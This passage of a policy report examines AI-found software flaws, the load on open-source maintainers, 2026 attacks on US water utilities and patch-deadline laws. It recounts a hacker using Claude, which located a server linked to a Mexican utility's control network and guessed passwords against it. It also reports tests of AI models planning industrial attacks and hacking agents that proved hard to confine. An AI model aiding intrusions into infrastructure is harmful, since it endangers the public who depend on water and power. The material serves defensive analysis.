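VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, and its report ends with an advertisement for its products. Cornelißen thinks this helps explain the report's tone but doesn't make its numbers wrong. Anthropic has at least as strong an interest, since Glasswing is an advertisement for what its models can do.

The public counts also leave out most of what Glasswing's partners fix in their own software. According to Anthropic's May update, Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The update also reports that companies using Claude Security, a separate Anthropic product, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code in three weeks.

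Outsiders can't check most of these private figures, but if they are roughly right, partners fixed far more flaws than the dashboard shows. Mozilla alone repaired nearly three times as many flaws in one release as all the open-source projects on the dashboard had repaired by May, most likely because it has paid engineers who can change the code without waiting for anyone else. A shortage of engineering time therefore seems to limit repair more than the model's abilities do.

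### The burden on maintainers

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. In May, he spent hours on five findings from Mythos Preview that had arrived labelled as confirmed. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a low-severity vulnerability.

Anthropic had sent curl 45 reports by November, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck gives the status of 34 of them: 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and nine were awaiting a verdict. If each report took two hours to check, all 45 would take more than two working weeks, and they have so far led to six minor repairs.

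Curl's maintainers have rejected 76% of the reports they have judged, while the outside firms rejected only 6% of theirs. VulnCheck attributes the curl reports to Anthropic's newer scanning service, which sends reports that nobody has reviewed, so the two sets of reports are not alike. Maintainers also apply a stricter test than the firms, which may count a bug as valid even if the maintainer thinks it falls outside what the program is meant to protect against. Years of expert scrutiny have also probably left curl with few serious flaws, which makes it hard for any scanner to do well there.

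Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, because so many were arriving. This saves the maintainers from handling each report in private. Attackers can also read about these flaws as soon as the maintainers do, but that seems acceptable for minor flaws.

Some maintainers have temporarily paused their work. The security team of the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects, paused all non-emergency operations from 17 September to 6 October, following curl's example from the summer. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, writes that unpaid volunteers do most of the security work in the JavaScript world and that the foundation wanted to show them that taking a break is fine. No emergency arose during the pause. The team published 34 CVE records in September, its highest monthly total so far, despite being closed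 for nearly half the month. It had published 146 since January, compared with three in all of 2025.

Anthropic is responsible for only a small part of this flood. Gascón reports that the number of CVE records published worldwide by late October was up 123% from the year before, and according to VulnCheck's figures, only about one in 200 records credits Anthropic. Stopping Glasswing would therefore give maintainers little relief. But an unknown number of reports never led to a record, so Anthropic may account for a larger share of the reports maintainers have to check than of the published records.

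### Anthropic's OSS Scanner

Anthropic responded by launching OSS Scanner on 8 October. Projects that sign up get free, regular scans from Anthropic's strongest models. Each report includes a demonstration of the flaw, an explanation and suggested ways to patch it. The reports go to the maintainers without prior human review. Anthropic said it had found over 29,000 candidate flaws by then but had reviewed only about 6,000.

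Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, objects that the service solves Anthropic's problem by moving the checking to the maintainers, and will help them only if they have time for it. Anthropic partly accepts this, and *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as meant for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. Joining is voluntary, and well-staffed projects get their reports sooner, but the service offers little to the projects furthest behind.

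Sending unreviewed reports also created avoidable work. In October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 of them directly to maintainers who had asked for every report. By 2 November it had lowered the count to 3,225 because it had discovered that many reports repeated its own earlier findings. The maintainers had already received the repeats, so some of them presumably investigated the same flaw twice. Software could catch many repeats before they are sent, with little effort.

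Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI scanning project that checks each finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the flaws. Cornelißen naturally favours this approach, and a small project can choose flaws that are easy to confirm. But 80% is so far above Glasswing's 12% that the checking probably explains some of the difference.

Money could pay for more of that checking. The Atlantic Council notes that seven technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have funded $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers deal with reports. *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic eventually wants to automate most of the checking and patching, and describes the company's new help for operators of essential services. But in DARPA's competition,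 one in six patches from the best-scoring system was wrong. At that rate, somebody who understands the program would still have to read every patch. Maintainers would still save some time, because reading a patch is usually quicker than writing one.

### How long the head start lasts

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, made the general argument for this kind of programme in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argues that society should make the most of "adaptation buffers" to prepare. These are the periods between the first demonstration of a capability and the point when it becomes widely available. She calls this approach more realistic and less authoritarian than stopping dangerous models from spreading, which many people think governments must do because they worry that advanced AI could help terrorists or criminals do enormous damage.

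The argument depends on how long the buffer lasts and how much can be repaired in that time. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight (downloadable) models trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. If that lag is counted from Glasswing's launch on 7 April, an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview would be due between 7 October and 7 November.

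It is uncertain whether any open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview yet. Epoch's estimate describes a typical lag, but Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance, so open-weight developers may need longer than usual to match it. The UK AI Security Institute reported that it was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step attacks. Running the best open-weight models through the same simulations would answer the question more directly than any average. Attackers may also have had some help before an open-weight model caught up, because Anthropic has since released models of this class to the public as Claude Fable, with classifiers that people will try to evade.

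Six to seven months leaves little time to spare. If maintainers use the full 90 days and users then take three months to install the patch, about 180 days will have passed, leaving at most a month to find and check the flaw. Three months is realistic, since Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that the credit-rating company Moody's had found exploited vulnerabilities typically take that long to patch. Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw from Mythos Preview. That speed would fit the timetable comfortably, but in May the average could only include flaws already patched.

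The backlog of flaws reported but not known to be patched also grew during the buffer, from 1,499 on 22 May to 4,458 on 2 November. Over that period, Anthropic's total of reported flaws rose by about 21 a day and its total of patched flaws by about three. At that patching rate, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years. The true backlog is smaller, because some reports are wrong and some patches go uncounted, but it would have to be less than a sixth of the recorded size to be cleared within another seven-month buffer.

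Glasswing has therefore given a valuable head start to companies that can repair their own code, and a much smaller one to volunteer projects. Toner's argument still holds, since even partial repairs leave attackers with fewer targets. But the buffer has to include money and people for repairs, because early access to a model provides neither.

Obscure software is a further problem. Human attackers used to ignore it because an exploit took weeks to build and each program had few users. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents remove this protection, since they can try thousands of targets cheaply and profit even if few attacks succeed. OSS Scanner gives priority to established projects with many users, which is sensible when checking is scarce but leaves out the programs whose risk rises most as attacks get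 cheaper.

Safeguards on hosted models don't apply to attackers who run open-weight ones. Zhuo and colleagues therefore want defenders to develop their own hacking agents, confine them to audited test environments, and use what they learn to build purely defensive agents. The Hugging Face incident, five months after their paper, showed how hard such agents are to confine.

### How a patch can help attackers

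An attacker can compare a program's code before and after a patch, see which lines changed, and work out how to exploit the flaw on computers that have not installed the update. This is especially easy with open-source software, because the changes are public. Developing an exploit this way used to take a skilled person days or weeks. ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July, measures much the same skill.

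Suppose a million devices need a patch, and each day 2% of those still without it install it. After *t* days the number exposed is

1,000,000 × 0.98ᵗ

About 545,000 devices are still exposed if an attacker needs 30 days to build an exploit, and 980,000 if the attacker needs one day. Users would have to install the patch about 23 times as fast to reduce the number exposed after one day to 545,000. Withholding the patch would be worse, because an attacker who found the flaw independently could then exploit every device.

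The large number of patches makes it harder to install them quickly. In the week of 20 October, administrators faced critical flaws in PHP, Node.js and GitLab, all widely used by software developers, as well as a compromised certificate authority. Anthropic advises companies to test and install patches faster, which some governments now require by law, and to rely more on measures that work whatever the flaw is, such as a second proof of identity at login.

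### Rewriting software in safer languages

A more permanent remedy is to make certain kinds of flaw impossible. Much of the world's basic software is written in C or C++, languages that leave the programmer to manage memory. If a program reserves space for 32 characters and then copies in 100, the extra ones overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and an attacker who chooses them carefully may be able to take control. Rust, a newer language, prevents most such errors. Its compiler, the tool that turns code into a working program, rejects code it cannot show to be safe, unless the programmer has marked it as an exception.

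Anthropic's dashboard gives an idea of how much this could achieve. About two thirds of the roughly 95 CVE records it listed in November describe memory errors, such as writing past the end of a reserved space or using memory after the program has released it. The list is not a random sample of software flaws, partly because models can easily confirm an error that crashes a program.

A move to Rust would not fix most of the remaining third. These include the wolfSSL flaw, a mistake in the logic for checking certificates, and the Ghost flaw, where the program treated text from strangers as safe. Some memory errors would also remain. One on the list was in Firecracker, Amazon's Rust software for running isolated virtual computers, and another was in a Rust file in Suricata, a program that monitors networks for intruders. Rust programs often have to bypass some of the language's memory-safety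 checks when they deal directly with hardware or older C code, and such code needs just as much checking as before.

The usual objection to rewriting software has been the labour it takes, and AI has greatly weakened that objection. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to Rust in 11 days. The original was about 535,000 lines of Zig, a language that leaves more of memory safety to the programmer than Rust does. The same job would once have taken a team many months.

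The port was fast, but its speed doesn't show that the new code is secure. It covered nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person can review. Someone reading 500 lines an hour would need more than six months of full-time work to read the original code once. Automatic tests can do some of the checking, but in DARPA's competition, patches that passed every test were often wrong. A translation can also copy a mistake in the program's logic into the new language, or introduce a new one that nobody has tested for.

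Rewriting therefore makes most sense for small pieces of code that handle data from strangers, such as the parts that open images or read network messages. Memory errors are common there, and a person can still review the new code. Users would have to install the new version like any other patch, so old routers that don't get patched would not benefit. Running the same AI scanner over the old and new versions of Bun would be an inexpensive way to start measuring whether the rewrite made it safer.

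## Protecting American water systems

Water utilities often can't install security patches. In summer 2026, hackers disrupted dozens of American water systems, mainly through equipment that anyone on the internet could reach.

### How the office, the controllers and the pumps connect

A water utility has an office network for email and billing, and a separate set of computers, called operational technology, that controls physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Most of these are programmable logic controllers, small rugged machines that each repeat a simple program. A controller at a water tower might start a pump when the water level drops below 60% and stop it at 90%. Operators watch levels and pressures on a control-room screen and can change the settings from there.

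The two networks are usually connected, for instance through a server that passes pump data to the office. Remote sites provide another way in. A pump station far from the plant may be linked by a cellular modem, and if the installer connected the modem directly to the controller, a stranger can reach the controller too.

This equipment stays in service for decades. Operators often can't take it offline to patch it, so known flaws can stay open for years, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*. A failed update could stop a town's water. Operators can safely test an update on spare equipment first, but a small utility is unlikely to have any. The oldest devices may have no patch at all because the manufacturer has stopped supporting them.

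Few water utilities have anyone to do security work. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) counts some 45,000 American systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer, and cites an estimate that about 80% of all water systems lack even basic security practices. Local plants often lack both the money and the know-how to install patches, according to Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026).

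### The attacks of summer 2026

Hackers affiliated with Iran have disrupted controllers at American water, energy and local government sites since at least March 2026, according to a joint assessment by seven federal agencies, the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The hackers found controllers exposed to the internet and connected to them with the manufacturers' own programming software. Patching alone would not have stopped them, because this method needs no exploit, as Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) points out.

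The hackers disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could have become unsafe without the operators knowing. An earlier Iranian campaign, which began in 2023, compromised at least 75 devices. A security executive quoted in SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* says those hackers simply changed default passwords and posted political messages on screens.

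A larger and cruder wave of attacks came at the end of July. McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* that an operator in Braham, Minnesota, arrived one Monday morning to find the treatment plant's pump not working. Hackers had targeted more than 30 water systems in the state. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a notice issued by the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency on 30 July, describes how the hackers changed the controllers' network addresses, so that the utilities' own systems lost contact with them, and set passwords that locked the operators out.

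By then, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, some with flooding or a loss of pressure. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. In an alert the same day, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) mentioned boil-water notices and utilities that had to run equipment by hand for long periods.

The damage was still limited. WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* reports that Braham's plant was offline for nearly two hours, though it dates the attack to 13 July, two weeks earlier than other accounts. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, summarizing NBC's reporting, found no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe.

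In late August, CISA said that more than 100 internet-exposed systems had been targeted in July. It said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. Headlines reported this as 100 utilities, but CISA's count could include several systems at one utility.

Responsibility for the July wave is less certain than for the campaign that began in March. American intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks, according to officials cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). On 4 August, the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) noted that the federal government had not officially confirmed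 this.

### What AI is known to have done

Neither of the federal notices of 30 July mentions AI. The hackers had little need for it, because they were changing settings on devices that were open to the internet, some of which apparently had no password.

The official warning about AI came three weeks later, when five agencies reported in the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that hackers were using AI-written scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers. The FBI had seen the late-July method only on Rockwell Automation controllers. The Iran-affiliated group had also targeted one Siemens series since March, but the agencies did not attribute the scripts to it. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, describes the hackers using the scripts as unidentified.

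The agencies present the scripts as an observed fact. They assess that the purpose is probably to study targets and prepare for later disruption. They list damaged equipment and safety incidents as possible consequences, but report none that the scripts had caused.

The best-documented use of AI against a water utility happened in Mexico. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes a hacker who used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026, including the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Once the hacker was inside the utility's office network, Claude found a server that linked to the control network and identified it as valuable, although the hacker had shown no previous interest in control equipment. Claude then tried long lists of likely passwords, but none worked, and Dragos found no evidence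 that the hacker reached the control network.

In this case AI took only hours to supply industrial knowledge that the hacker seems to have lacked, but a password that nobody could guess was enough to stop the attack at that server. Dragos concludes that current models offer attackers no new industrial techniques, and that no real intrusion it knows of shows AI disrupting infrastructure on its own. It reaches these conclusions even though it sells security for industrial networks and so might have a reason to play up the danger.

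### Tests of AI planning and attack

Frenos, a company that sells security products, published a study in October 2026 of how well ten AI models plan attacks on industrial systems. It ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, gives these success rates for complete plans:

| Models | Attempts that succeeded |
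|---|---|
| The three best | about 90% |
| The strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Three models that Frenos counted as frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| The strongest American open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. They also can't tell whether the frontier models with low scores lacked the ability or refused to help, and a refusal is much less reassuring if someone can bypass it. The foreign open-weight model's score matters most for the near future, because attackers can already download that model.

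The study may understate what AI can do, since Frenos used a fairly simple set-up and its chief technology officer thinks better tools would have raised the scores. But the models received information about their targets that a real attacker would have to gather.

Planning an attack is also much easier than carrying it out. Suppose a correct plan has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of working on real equipment. If the steps are independent, the whole attack works only 35% of the time. That would protect a single town fairly well, but an attacker who doesn't care which town suffers can try others. Three attempts give a 72% chance of at least one success.

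*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models in eight scenarios on isolated industrial equipment. The models met every objective and moved physical equipment. In one case, they took just over 16 minutes to get from a breach at the edge of the network to the control network. Booz Allen sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, but they still weaken the hope that unfamiliar equipment will hold attackers back for long.

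### Keeping attackers away from the controllers

The first defence is to take controllers off the public internet. This would have stopped the method used in July, and it also protects against flaws that only the attacker knows about, because the attacker can't send anything to the controller to exploit them. Finding every connection is difficult, however. CISA warns that operators, suppliers and contractors have installed unrecorded cellular modems that routine scans miss, so it advises even well-run utilities to check for them.

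The second defence is to separate the control network from the office network, so that a hacker who tricks someone in billing can't go on to reach the pumps. A firewall between the two lets through only approved traffic. The firewall still helps if a controller has an unknown flaw, but not if the firewall itself has one. A one-way gateway is stronger because its hardware can only send data from the pumps to the office, and no software flaw can reverse that. It can't carry commands to the pumps either, so a utility that needs remote control must have another connection.

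That connection should go through a secure gateway, a separate machine that checks who is connecting before it passes anything on. The gateway can require a second proof of identity and accept only known computers. An attacker who exploits an unknown flaw in the gateway could still get through. But the utility can patch the gateway far more easily than the controllers behind it, because restarting the gateway doesn't stop the water. For a utility with old equipment, this may be the gateway's main benefit.

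Strong passwords are cheap and would have helped in July, but they don't protect against a flaw that bypasses the login. The FBI and EPA also recommend turning the switch on each controller to the "run" position, which blocks changes to its program. Staff have to check the program first, or they may lock in a version that a hacker has already altered.

Utilities that share a supplier may also share weaknesses that the supplier introduced. The FBI and EPA noticed that several of the July victims had similar network set-ups provided by outside companies. Hackers who had worked out how to attack one could probably attack the others in the same way. In August a ransomware group claimed responsibility for leaking nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, which supplies control equipment to water utilities. One security executive told SC Media that the files describe customers' systems in detail. If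 so, an AI model could help attackers use them to build tools that target particular sites.

### Detecting intruders and running by hand

When these barriers fail, the utility has to detect the intruder. This should be easier on a control network than on the office network, because controllers exchange much the same messages with the same few machines every day. Software can learn that pattern and raise an alarm if an unfamiliar laptop starts rewriting a controller's settings. It doesn't need to know which flaw the intruder used, so it also works against unknown flaws. Attackers can disguise scripts as monitoring tools to blend in with normal traffic, and a patient attacker who mostly reads data may succeed.

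An alarm is useful only if someone responds to it. Staff who work 40 hours a week are away 76% of the time, and the fastest attack in Booz Allen's laboratory would have ended before most people could drive to the plant. Small utilities therefore need someone outside the utility to monitor their systems, and a way to cut the connection remotely.

The last defence is to run the equipment by hand. Most of the utilities affected in July kept operating this way, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. Manual operation works against known flaws, unknown flaws and stolen passwords, because a person turning a valve doesn't depend on the controller.

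Stored water gives staff time to reach a plant that has shut down. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) describes a town whose water tower kept the supply going after the plant shut down. A tower needs no computer because gravity supplies the pressure. A town that uses 400,000 litres a day and has 300,000 litres in its tower can manage for about 18 hours without a pump.

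The labour is harder to sustain. Suppose a utility has 24 sites that each need a 30-minute visit, including the drive, every four hours. One person can cover eight sites, so the utility needs three people on duty at all times. That takes nine eight-hour shifts a day, and many small utilities have fewer than nine employees.

Staff also have to realise they need to take over. The July lockouts made the need obvious, but in the campaign that began in March, hackers altered what the screens displayed, and an operator who sees normal readings has no reason to drive out and check. Regularly checking a gauge that isn't connected to the network would catch some of these cases. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to practise manual operation, which seems right, because a crew that has relied on automatic control for years may not remember how to work without it.

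### Three programmes and how far they reach

Three new programmes offer utilities outside help.

| Programme | Began (2026) | What it provides | Reported reach | Results reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Watershed 250 | 31 August | Free help from security and technology companies | Texas only, with no number of utilities given | None |
| Water Watch Center | August | Free intrusion detection and advice | More than 100 systems have made contact, and utilities in 26 states are getting help | None on security |
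| Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | 8 October | Claude models, engineers and threat research | 11 partner companies, with no number of utilities given | None |

Project Watershed 250 is a six-month pilot backed by the White House, so it should end around the end of February 2027. *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (Sabin, 2026) lists 13 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos, that look for weaknesses in utilities' systems and help fix them. The White House had been working on the pilot for months before the July attacks, and officials say its lessons will guide a possible expansion to other states.

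The Water Watch Center is a joint project of the National Rural Water Association and DEF CON Franklin, a group of volunteer hackers. Geller (2026) explains in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* that the centre pays security companies to monitor rural utilities. This suits small systems well, since they usually have no security staff and nobody to answer an alarm at night. Teale (2026) reports in *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* that more than 100 systems have contacted the centre, though the number it already monitors may be lower.

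Anthropic's programme works through the companies that utilities already rely on. One of the 11 partners is Rockwell Automation, which made the controllers attacked in July and could make its future products safer by default. Anthropic is starting with a small group of providers. Constantin reports that Anthropic has not said who will pay for the computing, and that it is unclear how partners will test fixes without interrupting service. Better models can find flaws in controllers but can't supply a utility with spare pumps or night staff, and Anthropic acknowledges that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

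All this is small compared with the sector. The United States has 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. Even if the centre already protected 100 of them, that would be about one in 1,500. Many of the 152,000 serve places such as campsites, so the 45,000 small systems that Kramer and colleagues count are a fairer comparison. At its pace since August, the centre would need about a century to hear from all of them. It is only a few months old and may speed up, but it would have to grow enormously.

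None of the three has published a measure of whether utilities are safer. A simple measure would be the number of exposed controllers that participating utilities have online before they join and six months later, which could be counted with the internet-scanning services hackers already use to find them. The Texas pilot could report this figure before anyone decides whether to expand the pilot.

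### The failed federal rule

All three programmes are voluntary, so they tend to reach the utilities that know they have a problem. In 2023 the EPA tried to reach the rest with a memo that interpreted existing rules on water systems as covering cybersecurity, which would have required states to check it during their regular inspections. States and industry groups challenged the policy in court, and the EPA withdrew it.

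Congress had never clearly given the EPA power to set broad cybersecurity requirements for water systems. Kramer and colleagues explain that the agency can still require risk assessments and emergency plans, and act on critical flaws in an emergency. But many of the smallest systems fall outside even these powers.

Another objection to mandatory checks is cost. An inspector can tell a town with two water workers that its controllers are obsolete, but the town still has to find the money to replace them. The objection is much weaker for the faults hackers used in July, since setting a password costs almost nothing. Taking a controller off the internet can cost more if one operator relies on that connection to run several distant sites, because the utility then has to buy and maintain a gateway. A narrow rule against exposed controllers, with a grant for gateways, would avoid most of the expense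 of a general standard. Regulators could also check compliance by scanning the internet instead of visiting 45,000 plants.

*What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports that support for stricter oversight and more funding grew after the attacks. Senators Amy Klobuchar and Adam Schiff have introduced a bill that would set tiered standards and provide $600 million a year for water cybersecurity. Kramer and colleagues also want the federal government to pay for stronger defences at large utilities and hands-on help for small ones.

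An equal split of the $600 million among the roughly 50,000 systems that Kramer and colleagues count would give each one $12,000 a year. That might buy a gateway and some monitoring, but it is far less than a security engineer's salary, so most small systems would still have to share staff through something like the Water Watch Center. Other federal support has become less certain. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) quotes a security researcher who warns that recent cuts to federal cybersecurity resources, and doubts about grants to state and local governments, leave communities more exposed.

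## Laws and deadlines for fixing insecure technology

The US federal government sets deadlines for its own agencies to install patches, but no general rule requires American water utilities to repair insecure controllers. The European Union instead puts its main duties on manufacturers, and its law mostly covers writing patches.

### The American directive

CISA keeps a public list of flaws that attackers have used, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog. It began in November 2021 alongside Binding Operational Directive 22-01, which ordered federal agencies to fix recent flaws on the list within 14 days and older ones within six months. By 5 December 2026 the list had 1,814 entries with due dates, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*.

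On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced this order with Directive 26-04. CISA (2026) gave AI as one reason, because it may shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks. The deadline now depends on four questions: whether outsiders can reach the vulnerable machine over the internet, whether the flaw is on the list, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether the attacker would gain total or only partial control of the machine. CISA publishes the answers to the last three for every flaw with a CVE number, and each agency works out the first for itself.

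Four such questions have 16 possible combinations of answers. *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from the security company Tenable, assigns each combination one of five deadlines.

| Deadline | Example of a flaw that gets it |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for earlier break-ins | On the list, and gives total control |
| 3 days | Not on the list, but on an exposed machine, easy to automate and gives total control |
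| 14 days | Most other flaws on the list |
| 60 days | On an unexposed machine, easy to automate, but gives only partial control |
| Next major upgrade | None of the four conditions applies |

An agency may get more time to fix a flaw if it takes the machine off the internet, and it gets less time if CISA adds the flaw to the list.

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) binds federal civilian agencies but exempts national security systems and some systems run by the military and the intelligence agencies. Contractors have to comply only if their contracts require it, as Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains. The directive does not apply to states, towns or other private companies.

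Federal law obliges agencies to comply, but the 2021 order did not penalise those that missed its deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, and CISA announced no fines with the new one. By contrast, FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, will revoke the certification of any service that is not following matching rules after 7 March 2027 (FedRAMP, 2026). Losing certification could cost a company that depends on government customers more than a fine would.

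Agencies have to meet the new timelines from 7 December 2026, so nobody can yet measure whether they do.

### The European Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's law covers hardware and software that connects to a network, from routers to business programs, and takes effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report certain flaws and incidents, and the reporting website opened the same day, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026). *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies had previously shared such information mostly by choice.

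Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must report a flaw in their product once they have "reliable evidence" that somebody is exploiting it maliciously (quoted in ComplexDiscovery, 2026). They must notify a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. The deadlines are 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for the main notification and 14 days for a final report (itcko, *Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security. Organisations that support open-source projects have to report too, as far as they take part in development (ENISA, *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*, 2026).

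The 14 days start when a fix or workaround becomes available, so a manufacturer that takes six months to write a patch can still file every report on time. The duty to repair comes from the rest of the Act, which applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then be barred from selling products with known exploitable flaws, and will have to fix new flaws "without delay" and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. This would help owners of devices like the unsupported routers described earlier, but only if the devices are sold after the rules start. "Without delay" is vaguer than three days, and regulators and courts will have to decide what it means.

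The largest fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €600 million. ComplexDiscovery's list of the parts of the Act that apply early does not include the article on fines, so authorities probably can't impose these fines until December 2027. That would leave 15 months in which companies risk little by missing a report.

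### The British bill

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would put duties on the operators of essential services and the technology companies they depend on. The version introduced in November 2025 would extend existing rules to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computers. They would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and follow up within 72 hours. The maximum fine would be £17 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher.

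In August 2026 the government proposed further measures for the bill, including a possible ban on buying from risky suppliers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). An amendment of 19 October is meant to help the government find out how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. More detailed rules would follow after consultation with industry.

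| Law | Who has the duty | What triggers it | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 26-04 | Federal civilian agencies | A flaw on one of their machines | 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next upgrade | No announced fine, but cloud suppliers can lose certification |
| EU Act, since September 2026 | Manufacturers | Evidence that somebody is exploiting a flaw in their product, or a severe incident | 24 hours for the first warning | Fines, probably only from December 2027 |
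| EU Act, from December 2027 | Manufacturers | Selling the product, or finding a flaw in it | Repair "without delay" | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
| UK bill, as introduced | Essential services and their technology suppliers | A serious incident | 24 hours for the first report | Up to £17 million or 4% of turnover |

None of these would make an ordinary company install a patch by a given date. A dentist in Ohio will get safer products if manufacturers apply the European rules worldwide, but no one can order the dentist to update them.

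### Do deadlines speed up repair?

Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for security weaknesses, found in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024) that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix flaws on CISA's list and 621 days to fix others. Even the listed flaws took far longer to fix than the 14 days that agencies had.

The deadlines may have caused only part of this difference. Attackers use the listed flaws, so these flaws get news coverage and urgent warnings from the manufacturer, and security teams would have good reason to fix them first even without a deadline. CISA also lists a flaw only if there is a clear remedy, such as a patch. Flaws that nobody can fix stay in the other group and lengthen its median.

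The PHP emergency of October 2026 gives an idea of how much publicity can do without a deadline. PHP is a programming language that runs most of the world's websites. Its maintainers patched two critical flaws on 21 October, and dozens of governments and businesses took their sites offline while they dealt with the problem. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) cites a count of 42 million PHP services on the internet, of which more than 10 million, nearly a quarter, had the patch by 27 October. CISA had added the flaws to its list only on the evening of 26 October, so almost all of this patching happened before any federal deadline existed.

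A fairer test compares how quickly different organisations fix the same flaw. Bitsight found that federal agencies met CISA's deadlines more often than organisations that were free to ignore them. This is better evidence that the order had some effect, though agencies may also have larger security teams. CISA could provide stronger evidence by publishing how many agencies had fixed each flaw on the day it was listed and on the day the fix was due.

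An annual study by the telecoms company Verizon, cited by CISA officials in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, found that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year before. Most of these organisations had no legal duty to meet the deadlines, so the fall is weak evidence about federal agencies. But it suggests that publishing a list of urgent flaws isn't enough to keep repairs on schedule when the workload is growing.

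### Attacks that come before the deadline

Verizon's median time for a complete repair rose from 32 to 43 days, while attackers became much faster. Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, cites figures from the security company Checkmarx that put the median time from disclosure to first attack at 840 days in 2018 and under two days now. Part of this fall may be an artefact, because recent medians tend to leave out flaws that have been disclosed but not yet attacked. Even if the true figure were ten times as long, it would be under 20 days, still well short of the 43 days a repair takes.

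CISA normally adds a flaw to its list only after somebody has tried to exploit it. An agency can therefore meet its deadline and still be too late, as two cases from 2026 show.

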